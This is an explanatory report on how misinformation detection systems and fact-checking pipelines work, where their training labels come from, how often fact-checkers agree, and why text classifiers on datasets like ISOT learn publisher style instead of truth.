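# Misinformation detection systems: how they fail, the harm their errors do, and the risks of using them at scale

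## How misinformation detection systems are built and used

A misinformation detection system is a program, or a chain of programs and people, that assesses whether online content is false or misleading and triggers a response. Social media companies run the largest ones, which attach warning labels to posts, show some posts to fewer people and take a small number down. Fact-checking organisations use similar software to find claims worth investigating.

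Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Disinformation is the deliberate kind. For example, a person who invents a fake cure to sell pills produces disinformation, while someone who forwards it in good faith spreads misinformation. A detector (any automated system that scores content as likely false or misleading) usually cannot measure intent, so the broader term suits most detectors better. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of either term. In *SoK*, Xiao and Mayer (2025) reviewed 248 papers on automated detection and had to accept each paper's own definition. They knew of no reliable way to identify misinformation from the meaning of a statement alone.

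Detectors also differ in what they judge. Xiao and Mayer found five kinds of target: claims, news articles, individual accounts, networks of accounts together with their interactions, and whole websites. A claim is the smallest, and needs at least a subject, a predicate and an object ("the bridge has lost its roadway"). A verdict on a larger target applies to everything inside it, so a system that judges websites will flag even a correct football score if the site that published it has a terrible record.

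### One post, from selection to appeal

Suppose a Facebook user in Portugal posts a photograph of a collapsed bridge with the caption "Our bridge fell this morning and the news is hiding it." The photograph is genuine, but it was taken ten years ago and shows a different bridge in another country. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, works with independent fact-checkers outside the United States and has published the procedure it follows there.

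Popular platforms receive hundreds of thousands of posts a minute, so a program has to select posts for people to check. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, the signals include how people respond to a post, whether users flag it as false, and comments that express disbelief. Comments from people who recognise the foreign bridge could bring the post to a fact-checker's attention. Fact-checkers also find posts on their own. Meta's *Content that fact-checkers prioritise* excludes posts with no verifiable claim, general opinion and the speech of politicians, so the programme would not have acted on the claim about the bridge if a member of parliament had made it.

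While a selected post waits for review, Meta may place it lower in Feed, the main stream of posts. This is called demotion, which means showing a post to fewer people without removing it. A detector's mistake can therefore do some damage before a human gives the final verdict.

The next step is scoring or verification. A detector typically returns a score between 0 and 1, such as 0.83. If the detector is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, about 83 of every 100 posts with that score are misinformation. At Meta, a fact-checker then verifies the post, perhaps by phoning the town hall or tracing the photograph to its origin, and chooses a rating. Other systems automate verification too. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes one built on a large language model (LLM), a model that can write, summarise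 and judge text after being trained on very large amounts of it. For up to eight rounds, the system calls a web search, two searches of scholarly papers or a tool that runs code. It then returns a verdict with its confidence and reasoning.

Claim matching finds posts that repeat an already checked claim or image, so that the existing verdict can cover them. It can run before verification, as in the pipeline that *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes for a series of research tasks on automated fact-checking: find a claim worth checking, look for an earlier fact-check, gather evidence, verify the claim, and explain the result. It can also run afterwards. Instagram's *Reducing the distribution of false information* explains that once a fact-checker has rated a photograph, Instagram uses image matching to find other copies and label them automatically. Meta generally limits matching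 to identical and nearly identical content, because a small change of wording can make a false claim true. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact matches more broadly. Its tool, described in *How AI can help fact checkers*, compares everything the charity monitors with the claims it has recently checked, but it alerts a fact-checker, who can reject a bad match.

A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the value above which the system acts. The bridge post, which scored 0.83, gets flagged if the threshold is 0.8 but not if it is 0.9. The similarity score used to decide whether two photographs count as copies also needs a threshold.

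The platform then acts on the fact-checkers' rating. Under Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, a genuine image offered as proof of an unrelated event counts as False, so the bridge post is in the most heavily penalised group. The table lists the ratings and their consequences, most of which come from Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*.

| Rating | Meaning | Warning notice | Demotion | Kept out of ads and recommendations | Counts towards account penalties |
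|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | No basis in fact | Yes | Strong | Yes | Yes |
| Altered | Misleadingly edited or synthetic media | Yes | Strong | Yes | Yes |
| Partly False | Some factual inaccuracies | Yes | Weaker | Yes | No |
| Missing Context | Implies a false claim without stating it | Yes | Generally none | Yes | No |
| Satire, True | Satire that readers could misread; accurate content | No | None | No | No |

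People who try to share the bridge post now see a pop-up with the fact-checker's article, and those who shared it earlier get a notification, according to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*. The post stays up, since Meta does not remove content merely because a fact-checker rated it false. Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* limits removal to narrower cases, chiefly misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm and misinformation that could interfere with voting, such as a caption giving a false polling date.

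An account that repeatedly posts False or Altered content faces a further 90 days of penalties. Meta ranks all of the account's posts lower, including accurate ones, stops recommending the account and may warn people who try to follow it. Pages, groups and websites also can't advertise or earn money.

The loss of income seems patchy in practice. *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026), a study by the technology policy non-profit What To Fix, covers 290 Facebook pages that a Bosnian fact-checking organisation had each checked at least ten times between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 51 had at some point belonged to a programme through which Meta pays for content. Among the accounts that lost this income, 84% got it back, and more than half of the restrictions ended within a month. The ratings come from a single fact-checker in one small market, and Meta may have cancelled some of them, so the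 percentages may not hold elsewhere. Still, some accounts collected as many as 30 "false" ratings during one payment contract, so correctly identifying a repeat offender evidently doesn't guarantee a penalty.

Our Portuguese user can appeal, probably on terms like those in Instagram's help pages, which cover the same kind of rating on Instagram and Threads. The user can correct the post or dispute the rating with a source, but gets only one request per rating and must make it within seven days of the notice. Fact-checkers try to answer within three business days, and Meta automatically rejects requests still waiting after 14 days. Deleting the post does not remove the strike against the account. If several organisations rated the post, all of them must change their ratings before the restrictions end.

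Lead Stories, which has rated posts for Facebook, says on its *Contact* page that it cannot help users with labels that Facebook copied to their posts automatically, because only Facebook can remove them. On Instagram, a successful appeal removes the label, the demotion and the strike, but the post may never reach the readers it missed before then. For news, that may be most of its readers.

These ratings and penalties no longer apply to posts by users in the United States, where Meta has replaced its fact-checking partners with Community Notes. In this system, users write corrections, which appear once raters who usually disagree find them helpful.

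### Three families of detector

*Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) groups the common approaches by whether they use the text itself, outside evidence, or the pattern of sources and sharing.

Text classifiers take the words of a post or article and return a score. During training, a program adjusts the model until its scores fit examples that people have labelled true or false. The useful features are often word frequency, sentiment and genre. A caption saying that a bridge has collapsed might score high because it sounds alarmed, although its tone doesn't show whether the bridge fell.

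Detectors based on accounts and sharing patterns use signals such as an account's age and profile, and who passed a post to whom and when. They can be very accurate once a story has spread. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) cites results above 99% using four days of sharing data, but notes that this is too long to wait.

Some systems search the web, a database or earlier fact-checks for evidence and compare it with the claim. Their method is the closest to a human fact-checker's, but it depends on the evidence existing. *Spectral Analysis of Fake News Propagation* (2026) notes that reliable outside knowledge is often incomplete or unavailable. For example, an hour after a real collapse, there may be no report for the system to find.

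A working system can combine all three. Meta's selection stage relies partly on the reactions of users, while its fact-checkers supply the evidence.

### Counting the errors

A detector can flag accurate or legitimate content as misinformation, which is a false positive, or fail to flag misinformation, which is a false negative. If 10 of 100 posts are misinformation and a detector flags 12, at least 2 of those flags are false positives.

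| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 (correct) | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Accurate posts | 4 (false positives) | 86 (correct) | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are misinformation, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of all misinformation that the system flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Accuracy is the share of all posts that the detector gets right. It is 94% here, much higher than precision or recall, but a program that never flagged anything would still score 90%, because 90% of the posts are not misinformation.

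Raising the threshold usually means fewer false positives but more missed misinformation. Suppose the detector now flags only six posts, five of them correctly. Precision rises to 83%, and recall falls to 50%. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of examined content that is misinformation. On a real platform, that share may be far below the 10% assumed here.

### Who uses these systems, and since when

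Platforms can act on a verdict, but fact-checking organisations mostly want help earlier in the process. Cuartielles (2026) interviewed representatives of 20 such organisations in five southern European countries in 2024 and found that they used AI mainly to gather and monitor material and to detect claims. The International Fact-Checking Network surveyed 141 organisations in early 2025 and found that 30% had built AI into their work (IFCN, 2025). Some organisations use tools built by others, and Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* reports that 29 organisations in 14 countries used the charity's software that year.

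Governments also investigate misinformation. The US government used unpublished information to compile two lists of thousands of suspicious Twitter and Facebook accounts, and researchers have since trained detectors on lists like these. Researchers have also published many papers on detection. Of the papers in Xiao and Mayer's review that report performance, about 70% report accuracy above 80% on at least one task, but platforms still moderated content largely by hand in 2025.

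Much of this work goes back to the US presidential election of 2016. Facebook started its fact-checking programme late that year, and about 70% of the claim-checking papers that Xiao and Mayer reviewed cite the election as a motive. Evidence of foreign interference in the election also revived research on fake accounts. The pandemic prompted another wave of work. By July 2020, Full Fact's software had detected more than 500,000 claims about the coronavirus in British media that year, according to its *How we're using AI to scale up global fact checking* (2020). Facebook extended its penalties to individual accounts in 2021, according to its *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (2021). Community Notes began as a pilot on Twitter, now X, in the same year. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports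 that Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States, and that in September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards ending it there too, with no date set.

By May 2026, LLM agents, programs in which a language model searches and writes over many steps, were writing many of the Community Notes on X. The platform had opened Community Notes to automated writers in 2025. Eight of them wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these writers, which their own team built at X's parent company. It wrote 52% of the notes shown that June. One model ranks posts by how likely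 they are to get a helpful note, language models research the posts and draft notes, and other models reject weak drafts. Human raters still decide which notes appear.

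## Where the labels "true" and "false" come from

Researchers call the labels used to train a detector its ground truth, and they usually test the detector against more labels of the same kind. If the labels are wrong, the detector learns the mistakes, and repeating them raises its test score. *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2022) points out that anyone who builds such a model has to decide whose version of the truth counts. The labels come from fact-checkers, ratings of whole publishers, paid crowd workers, or stories that researchers made false on purpose.

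### What each source gets wrong

A fact-checker's verdict on a single claim is the most carefully made of these labels, because the fact-checker has looked for evidence and published the reasoning. About half of the claim-checking papers that Xiao and Mayer reviewed rely on one American organisation, PolitiFact, either directly or through LIAR, a 2017 collection of about 12,800 statements rated by PolitiFact.

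However, fact-checkers mostly pick claims that already look doubtful. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found that only 11% of articles at PolitiFact and 29% at Snopes, both American fact-checking sites, ended in a rating of True or Mostly True. Training data built from these verdicts therefore contains few ordinary true statements. Whether a claim deserves checking is also hard to label consistently. Nenno (2024), in *Is checkworthiness generalizable?*, trained models on one dataset of such decisions and tested them on others, where they often did worse than a random baseline.

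Organisations also word their verdicts differently, so anyone combining them has to translate them into a common scale. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) collected 118,112 fact-checks from 39 organisations and sorted the verdicts into six ratings. The researchers mapped 68 short verdicts by hand, which covered 72,309 fact-checks, and a language model labelled the remaining 45,800 or so. The model was 84.9% accurate in testing, and the researchers reviewed only the 1,564 labels in which its confidence was below 0.5. If that accuracy held for the rest, more than 5,000 labels in the dataset misstate what the fact-checker concluded.

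Labelling articles by publisher is much cheaper than using expert labels, which *Yesterday's News* (2024) calls "prohibitively expensive". Datasets that depend on expert labels also lag behind events. To label by publisher, a researcher takes a list of unreliable websites and counts every article on them as misinformation. But this means that accurate articles on those sites count as false, and an invented story in a respected newspaper counts as true. A classifier trained on these labels can also score well just by recognising the publisher.

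Crowd workers, whom researchers pay small sums to rate items online, can at least judge each article separately, but one worker's rating is noisy. In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020), students and freelancers rated the credibility of 50 articles. The correlation between the two groups was about 0.4 with one rater from each and rose to about 0.9 with 15 or more. Averaging reduces random error, but it doesn't show which experts the crowd should match, and the study's science and journalism experts differed from each other. Workers do seem to consider facts when they rate truthfulness. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found a correlation of 0.86 between their average scores for "correctness" and "overall truthfulness" on PolitiFact statements.

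Finally, researchers can make the falsehoods themselves. Xiao and Mayer describe datasets in which crowd workers wrote fake stories, researchers reversed verbs or replaced nouns in true ones, or satire stood in for misinformation. These labels are fairly reliable, but the examples are unlike typical misinformation. Replacing a noun might change the location of a collapsed bridge from Porto to Lyon, whereas a real hoax is more likely to pair a genuine photograph with a misleading caption. Satire is even worse, because a detector may learn to recognise jokes instead of misinformation.

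Annotators also disagree about claims written specifically for a dataset. FEVER, a widely used dataset, consists of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences and sometimes altered. Its annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.684, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (2020) reports a kappa of 0.637 for naturally occurring political claims.

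### One election, measured at 2% and at 40%

Publisher lists disagree so much that the choice of list can change how common fake news appears to be. In *Higher Ground?*, Bozarth, Saraf and Budak (2020) paired each of five published lists of fake news sites with each of three lists of traditional news sites, then applied all 15 pairs to the same tweets about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. The tweets linked to some 244,000 articles from December 2015 to the end of 2016. Among tweets that linked to a site on either list in a pair, the share linking to a fake news site ranged from about 2% to more than 40%, depending on the pair.

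The lists ranged from 175 sites to 1,183. About half the sites appeared on only one of the five lists, and 5.7% appeared on all of them. Most of the gap came from sites with a mixed record, which some compilers included and others left out. These sites had four to five times as many shares as the average site on the same list. Without them, the estimates fell to between 1.3% and 20.1%, still a fifteenfold difference.

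Other findings barely depended on the list. With every pair, fake news rose during the general election campaign, and fake news sites gave a larger share of their coverage to Clinton's emails than traditional sites did. So researchers can probably trust such lists for a trend in a heavily studied period, but not for a total. Most of the compilers had also published little or nothing about how they chose the sites, which makes it hard to argue that any one total is correct.

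### From six grades to two

Even when researchers agree on the source, they may not be using the same scale. Xiao and Mayer compare three common ones.

| Source | What people judge | Possible labels | What lies in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact and LIAR | Political statements | Pants-on-fire, false, barely-true, half-true, mostly-true, true | A statement that is partly accurate |
| FEVER | Claims written from Wikipedia | Supported, refuted, not enough information | A claim that the evidence doesn't settle |
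| GossipCop | Celebrity news stories | Scores from 0 to 10 | A story of middling credibility |

The middle categories of PolitiFact and FEVER mean different things. PolitiFact's "half-true" is a judgment about the statement itself, and more evidence wouldn't necessarily change it. FEVER uses "not enough information" when the evidence is insufficient to judge a claim, so new evidence might change the label. A researcher who combines the datasets has to either treat the two labels as equivalent, although they aren't, or drop the examples that carry them.

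Many researchers reduce LIAR's grades to true and false. Half-true is the largest grade, with about a fifth of the statements, so if one researcher counts it as true and another as false, they will train on opposite labels for all of those statements. Barely-true can also be labelled either way, and PolitiFact renamed that grade Mostly False in 2011.

Merging the labels also changes what counts as an error. If the line runs between half-true and barely-true, confusing those two labels counts as a full error, while confusing a ridiculous lie with a barely-true statement doesn't count at all. Xiao and Mayer found that accuracy fell sharply in studies of news articles when detectors had to choose among more than two classes, and that the papers reported the two-class score. Some of the high accuracy reported in this field therefore comes from giving detectors an easier task.

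### How often fact-checkers agree

If trained fact-checkers often disagree, a detector cannot match all of them. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. According to the *Matching claims appendix* to Lee and colleagues' study, two raters compared 1,178 PolitiFact articles with 325 from the Post and found only 77 statements that both had checked. The organisations agreed on 49 of these, or 64%. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reported a kappa of 0.52. The two organisations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods, and most of their disagreements were over ambiguous statements between true and false.

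PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, objected that Lim had matched the two scales too rigidly. She told Poynter (2017) that one "Pinocchio" on the Post's scale could correspond to either Mostly True or Half True on PolitiFact's. The communications scholar Michelle Amazeen had earlier found much more consistency in fact-checks of television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns, but she had treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same. In a Brazilian study that Altuncu and colleagues summarise, five organisations agreed on 97 of 142 overlapping fact-checks during the 2022 election, which is close to Lim's figure.

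The best evidence for high agreement comes from Lee and colleagues. They used software to match claims that Snopes and PolitiFact had both checked between 2016 and 2022, and found 749. The ratings were identical for 521, or 70%. Merging True with Mostly True, and False with Mostly False, raised agreement only to 74%. They then read the 228 pairs with different ratings:

- In 98, Snopes had used a finer category, such as Miscaptioned.
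- In 59, the two had focused on different parts of the claim. Both found that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise, but PolitiFact softened its rating to Mostly False because their office budgets had grown.
- In 57, the claims weren't really the same.
- In 13, one organisation had checked too early to reach a verdict. Snopes rated a rumour about the rapper DMX and a vaccine Unproven, and PolitiFact rated it False three days later.
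- One was a real contradiction, over whether "anyone" in a remark by the politician Ben Carson meant immigrants or all Americans.

One contradiction in 749 pairs is impressive, but the figure probably overstates how much the fact-checkers agree. The matching software had a precision of 0.75 on Lim's data, so perhaps a quarter of the pairs were not true matches, and the researchers read only the pairs with different ratings. Since most verdicts are False, two unrelated claims will often have the same rating and be counted as agreement. The checks also weren't fully independent, since PolitiFact cited Snopes's article on DMX. A difference in focus may be harmless to a reader who sees both articles, but a dataset keeps only the ratings.

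Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, found a similar pattern in how the Washington Post and PolitiFact treated Trump's false and misleading statements. The two agreed only moderately on how deceptive a statement was. They never disagreed on whether it was true or false, but they had little room to, because the sample consisted of statements already regarded as false or misleading.

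Agreement is lower when researchers ask several experts to rate the same material. An opinion piece in The Washington Stand, which is critical of fact-checkers, cites a 2021 study by Allen and colleagues in which three fact-checkers were unanimous on 49.3% of 207 articles, with a kappa of 0.38. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), one journalist's ratings correlated with another's at 0.60 for political articles and 0.47 for articles from non-mainstream sites. These experts couldn't choose claims with a clear answer, and whole articles often mix true and false claims. Their task is closer to labelling a dataset, so I would give their figures more weight here.

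The latest such test is *NewsBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI news reporting. When its experts verified claims, their agreement reached an alpha, a measure much like kappa, of only 0.39, and senior experts had to settle the final labels. A fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 cases in which an AI judge had called a claim false and the experts had called it true. In 60% of them, the AI was right or the claim was open to real dispute. For example, the experts had accepted a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained. Some of a detector's apparent false positives are therefore mistakes in the labels.

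### Yee's argument that the standards themselves move

The philosopher Adrian Yee (2025), in *The Limits of Machine Learning Models of Misinformation*, thinks disagreement is more than the measurement problem that all these studies take it to be. On his account, people judge something to be misinformation when it seems to break their community's conventions for that kind of information, usually conventions about what is true or misleading. A model can learn those judgments while the conventions are reasonably stable. But Yee argues that this stability is often temporary, so success on test data is weak evidence that a model will succeed later.

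Distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. Yee distinguishes five kinds that affect misinformation models, and traces the threat to changing standards, which can cause a shift even without new topics. For example, if a community comes to regard any undisclosed retouching of a news photograph as misleading, many of the labels on old photographs become wrong even though the photographs haven't changed.

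Yee considers three remedies. He finds larger fixed training sets inadequate, because the judgments in them still go out of date. He considers social engineering, which would shape people's standards to match the model, unethical. He prefers dynamic sampling, in which developers keep collecting fresh judgments and updating the model. This too has limits, because the values behind the judgments are hard to turn into code that keeps pace with them. Yee concludes that these models are at most a kind of recommender system, rather than "literal truth detectors". They predict what a community would accept, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like.

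But many claims are false by any standard. A photograph of a bridge in another country does not show a bridge in Portugal, whatever conventions people adopt. The agreement studies support this, since fact-checkers rarely contradict each other on outright falsehoods. Yee could fairly answer that falsity alone doesn't make something misinformation. Satire is false, and a community has to decide whether to treat it as a joke or a deception. Still, a system that finds the original photograph and its date has detected a falsehood, and "recommender system" seems a poor description of it.

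His argument is much stronger for content that misleads without being plainly false. Such content is common, and statements rated barely-true, half-true or mostly-true make up more than half of LIAR.

### Two contested labels

On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured" to the false claims it removed. People often call this the lab-leak ban, although the wording did not cover an accidental leak of a natural virus. On 26 May, the company updated its announcement, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation About COVID-19*, to say that it would no longer remove the claim "in light of ongoing investigations" into the origin of the disease. Earlier that day, President Biden had given US intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the question.

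Nobody had shown that the virus was man-made. Most of the agencies judged, with low confidence, that it probably had not been genetically engineered, according to the unclassified summary of their report that August. The mistake in February was to treat an unsettled claim as false, when FEVER's "not enough information" would have been the better label. The case supports Yee only weakly, because a fixed standard of evidence would have given the right answer throughout. But it does show how a dataset can become outdated, since any detector trained on removals from those 15 weeks would have learned a rule that Facebook later dropped.

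The dispute between the BMJ, a British medical journal, and Lead Stories fits Yee's argument better. On 2 November 2021 the BMJ published an investigation of Ventavia, a contractor in Pfizer's main COVID-19 vaccine trial. Ventavia had run three of the trial's 153 sites and handled only about 1,000 of its roughly 44,000 participants. A former employee, Brook Jackson, alleged that the company had falsified data and been slow to follow up side effects. Lead Stories, then one of Facebook's fact-checking partners, rated the article Missing Context and wrote in its headline that the journal "did NOT reveal disqualifying" flaws in the trial.

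The BMJ's editors, Fiona Godlee and Kamran Abbasi, replied in an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg on 17 December. They called the fact-check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible" and said that Lead Stories had identified no factual errors in the article. They also reported that Facebook had called the article "partly false" in messages to administrators of groups where people shared it, although Lead Stories had given it a different rating. Lead Stories stood by its rating, arguing that accurate material can still mislead without context.

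A dataset that merges Missing Context with False would give the BMJ's investigation the same label as invented cures, while one that labels articles by publisher would probably mark it true. The right label depends on whether "misleading" should cover an accurate article from which some readers may draw the wrong conclusion, and more facts about Ventavia would not settle that.

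## What classifiers measure in place of truth

A text classifier learns from the words of each article and a label, and it has no access to the events the articles describe. It can therefore learn only differences in wording between the articles labelled true and those labelled false. These differences often have more to do with who published an article than with whether it is accurate.

### From words to a score

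The simplest text classifiers start by counting words. Each article becomes a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary, most of them zero. Developers usually adjust the counts so that a word found in nearly every article matters less than a rare one.

The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. It then puts the total, z, through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5. Suppose that training has produced these (invented) weights, where a positive weight counts towards "false":

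| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| said | −1.5 |
| Wednesday | −1.0 |
| bridge | 0 |
| featured | +0.9 |
| video | +1.2 |

An article that uses "said", "Wednesday" and "bridge" once each has a total of −2.5 and a score of 0.08. One that uses "video", "featured" and "bridge" once each has a total of 2.1 and a score of 0.89, so most thresholds would flag it. But the two articles might describe the same bridge collapse, and neither score would change if no bridge had fallen.

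The training program chooses the weights by reducing a penalty. For each article, the penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. If the article that scored 0.89 is labeled "false", the penalty is about 0.12. If it is labeled "true", the penalty is about 2.2, and the program will lower the weights on "video" and "featured".

More recent classifiers replace word counts with embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from the whole passage. Word order and context affect the result, and passages with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. The last step is often still a logistic function. An embedding can hold far more information about what an article claims than word counts can, but training only uses that information if doing so reduces the penalty.

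### Why training favours the publisher

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, independent researcher Yuvraj Verma (2026) treats an article d as a pair (s, c) with a label y. The signature s is the publisher's style, formatting and editorial habits, and c is the content that bears on whether the article is true.

Suppose a dataset has 500 articles from a news agency, all labelled true, and 500 from disreputable websites, all labelled false. The rule "agency style means true" uses only style and makes no mistakes, so a rule based on content cannot beat it and may do worse. If 100 of the articles on the disreputable sites are accurate, a perfect fact-checker would be marked wrong on those 100 and score only 90%, because the labels depend on the publisher and not on whether each article is accurate.

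If articles are labelled by publisher and every label happens to be correct, a rule that recognises the publisher's style makes as few errors in training as a rule that checks the claim. Training then tends to favour whichever rule is easier to learn. Recognising style takes a few word weights, while checking a claim takes knowledge from outside the article. A bigger model or more data of the same kind wouldn't change this, since both rules would still make the same number of errors. Only training data with both true and false articles from the same publisher could separate them.

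According to Verma, a high test score is misleading when the mutual information between the signature and the label, I(s; y), is much larger in the dataset than in real use. Mutual information measures how much knowing the signature reduces uncertainty about the label. The signature is then a shortcut, a feature that is associated with the label in the training data but doesn't make a claim true or false.

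Xiao and Mayer describe a website classifier that may have learned partly to recognise dead websites. Only 34% of the misinformation sites in its training list were still active, compared with all of the real news sites.

### The ISOT audit

Verma tested this account on ISOT, one of the most widely used fake news datasets. It contains 21,417 Reuters articles and 23,481 from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged, mostly about US politics in 2016 and 2017. Researchers routinely report accuracy above 98% on it. Verma mainly used F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R) and reaches 1 only when a classifier makes no errors.

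Verma tested a model given only the subject field of each article in the ISOT dataset, and it had an F1 of 1.000. The field is always "politicsNews" or "worldnews" for Reuters articles, which are the ones ISOT labels true, and always one of six other values for the rest. Any study that left the field among its inputs could have reached a perfect score without using the text.

The text also contains clues to an article's label. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles, usually in the opening line, and in 0.04% of the fake ones. The dataset also contains 6,251 duplicates, so after a random split, 19.4% of the test articles appear word for word in the training set. Yet removing both the Reuters name and the duplicates lowered the classifier's F1 only from 0.9935 to 0.9814.

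These giveaways weren't the main reason for the high scores. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, and F1 was still 0.926. Training on just 543 articles gave 0.933, and headlines alone gave 0.927. The strongest words left after the clean-up included "said" and the days of the week for real articles, and "video", "featured image" and "Getty Images" for fake ones. The real and fake articles differ in their whole style of writing, so a researcher can't remove the difference by deleting individual words.

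Next, Verma trained models on some subjects and tested them on others. The real articles were Reuters reports on US politics in training and Reuters world news in the test. The fake articles also came from different subject categories in training and the test. The table compares the best of four word-count models with DistilBERT, a neural network of about 66 million parameters. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

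| Measure | Test material | Word-count model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Same subjects | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| F1 | New subjects | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| F1 with the original share of fakes | New subjects | 0.943 | 0.689 |
| AUC | Same subjects | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AUC | New subjects | 0.987 | 0.965 |
| AUC | LIAR statements | 0.562 | 0.569 |

The word-count model lost 18.4 points of F1, but the new test contained far fewer fake articles, 11.9% instead of 46.1%. With more real articles for every fake one, false positives make up a larger share of the flagged articles even if the model is just as good. Verma corrected for this by sampling the real articles to restore the original proportions, and F1 rose to 0.943. Roughly three quarters of the drop was therefore due to the changed proportions.

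The remaining loss matters a lot to publishers, even though it looks small. Verma's figures imply that the share of real articles wrongly flagged rose from about 0.6% to 5.5%, and that rate doesn't depend on the proportion of fakes in the test.

Verma also reports average precision, which measures how well a model ranks fakes above real articles. It fell by 5.2 points for the word-count model and 12.9 for DistilBERT. Average precision depends partly on the proportion of fakes, which changed between the tests, although Verma treats it as unaffected. A random ranking would score about 0.46 on the original test and 0.12 on the new one. The two models can still be compared because they were evaluated on the same tests, and AUC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of fakes, also fell further for DistilBERT.

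At its normal threshold, DistilBERT flagged more than three quarters of the Reuters world news articles as fake. The articles were in Reuters style, so the model can't simply have learned to recognise that style. Perhaps it had learned what Reuters coverage of US politics looks like and treated everything else as fake. The test changes subject and section together, so it doesn't show exactly which cue failed.

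Developers would have had no warning during development, because they choose between versions of a model by testing them on held-out articles about the training subjects, and DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.9995 on those articles. When Verma repeated the experiment with five random seeds, DistilBERT's average precision was below the word-count model's every time, although Verma tried only one neural network and didn't tune it.

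Finally, Verma trained three models on all of ISOT and tested them on 1,267 statements from LIAR, the collection of PolitiFact ratings. Their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and all three were less accurate than always answering "real", which would be right 56% of the time. This is the most damaging result, but the test was not entirely fair, because LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles 415, so the length of the texts changed as well as their sources. LIAR is also hard for models trained on it, one of which reached an accuracy of 64% in Xiao and Mayer's survey.

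The audit covers only one dataset, ISOT, and doesn't rule out that a classifier could learn something about truth from text. But Thibault and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, reviewed the field's datasets and also found some with spurious correlations or labels too poor to support general conclusions. Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, compared ISOT with three other collections and described substantial differences in their content and labelling policies.

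Verma recommends that researchers train one model on the metadata alone and another on 1% or 2% of the articles, count the duplicates, and test on unfamiliar subjects or sources. These checks are quick to run. All the experiments with word-count models took about twelve minutes on one computer. A near-perfect score from metadata or a few hundred articles is a good reason to doubt the score reported for the full dataset, though the checks don't repair the dataset.

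### What happens when only the facts change

Xiao and Mayer found the same weakness across the wider literature. Very few of the methods in the 248 papers they surveyed verified facts. Most measured a proxy, something that tends to accompany misinformation, such as angry language or a suspicious web address. Every method that judged whole articles relied on proxies. Among the papers on articles, 42% trained and tested on the same topic, which lets a model score well by learning the vocabulary of one story. Across the survey, fewer than 10% of the methods were tested on current data, and fewer than 5% on a live stream.

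The researchers chose highly cited papers published from 2009 to 2024, so the survey leans towards older methods. They left most systems based on large language models for later work. The survey is a good guide to the classifiers that gave the field its reputation for high accuracy, but not to the best systems of 2026.

They also tried to rerun some of the work, but fewer than 30% of their attempts to get both code and data succeeded. They replicated three detectors, one each for articles, accounts and websites.

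The article detector was a neural network that Nasir and colleagues published in 2021. Its accuracy was 0.995 on ISOT, as the original paper had reported, but only 0.521 on 804 articles about the Syrian war. Xiao and Mayer then collected 100 excerpts from Reuters and 100 from the New York Times in May 2023. They made half of each set false by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics, without changing the style.

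| Excerpts | All accurate | Half edited to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 0.727 | 0.507 |
| New York Times | 0.673 | 0.492 |

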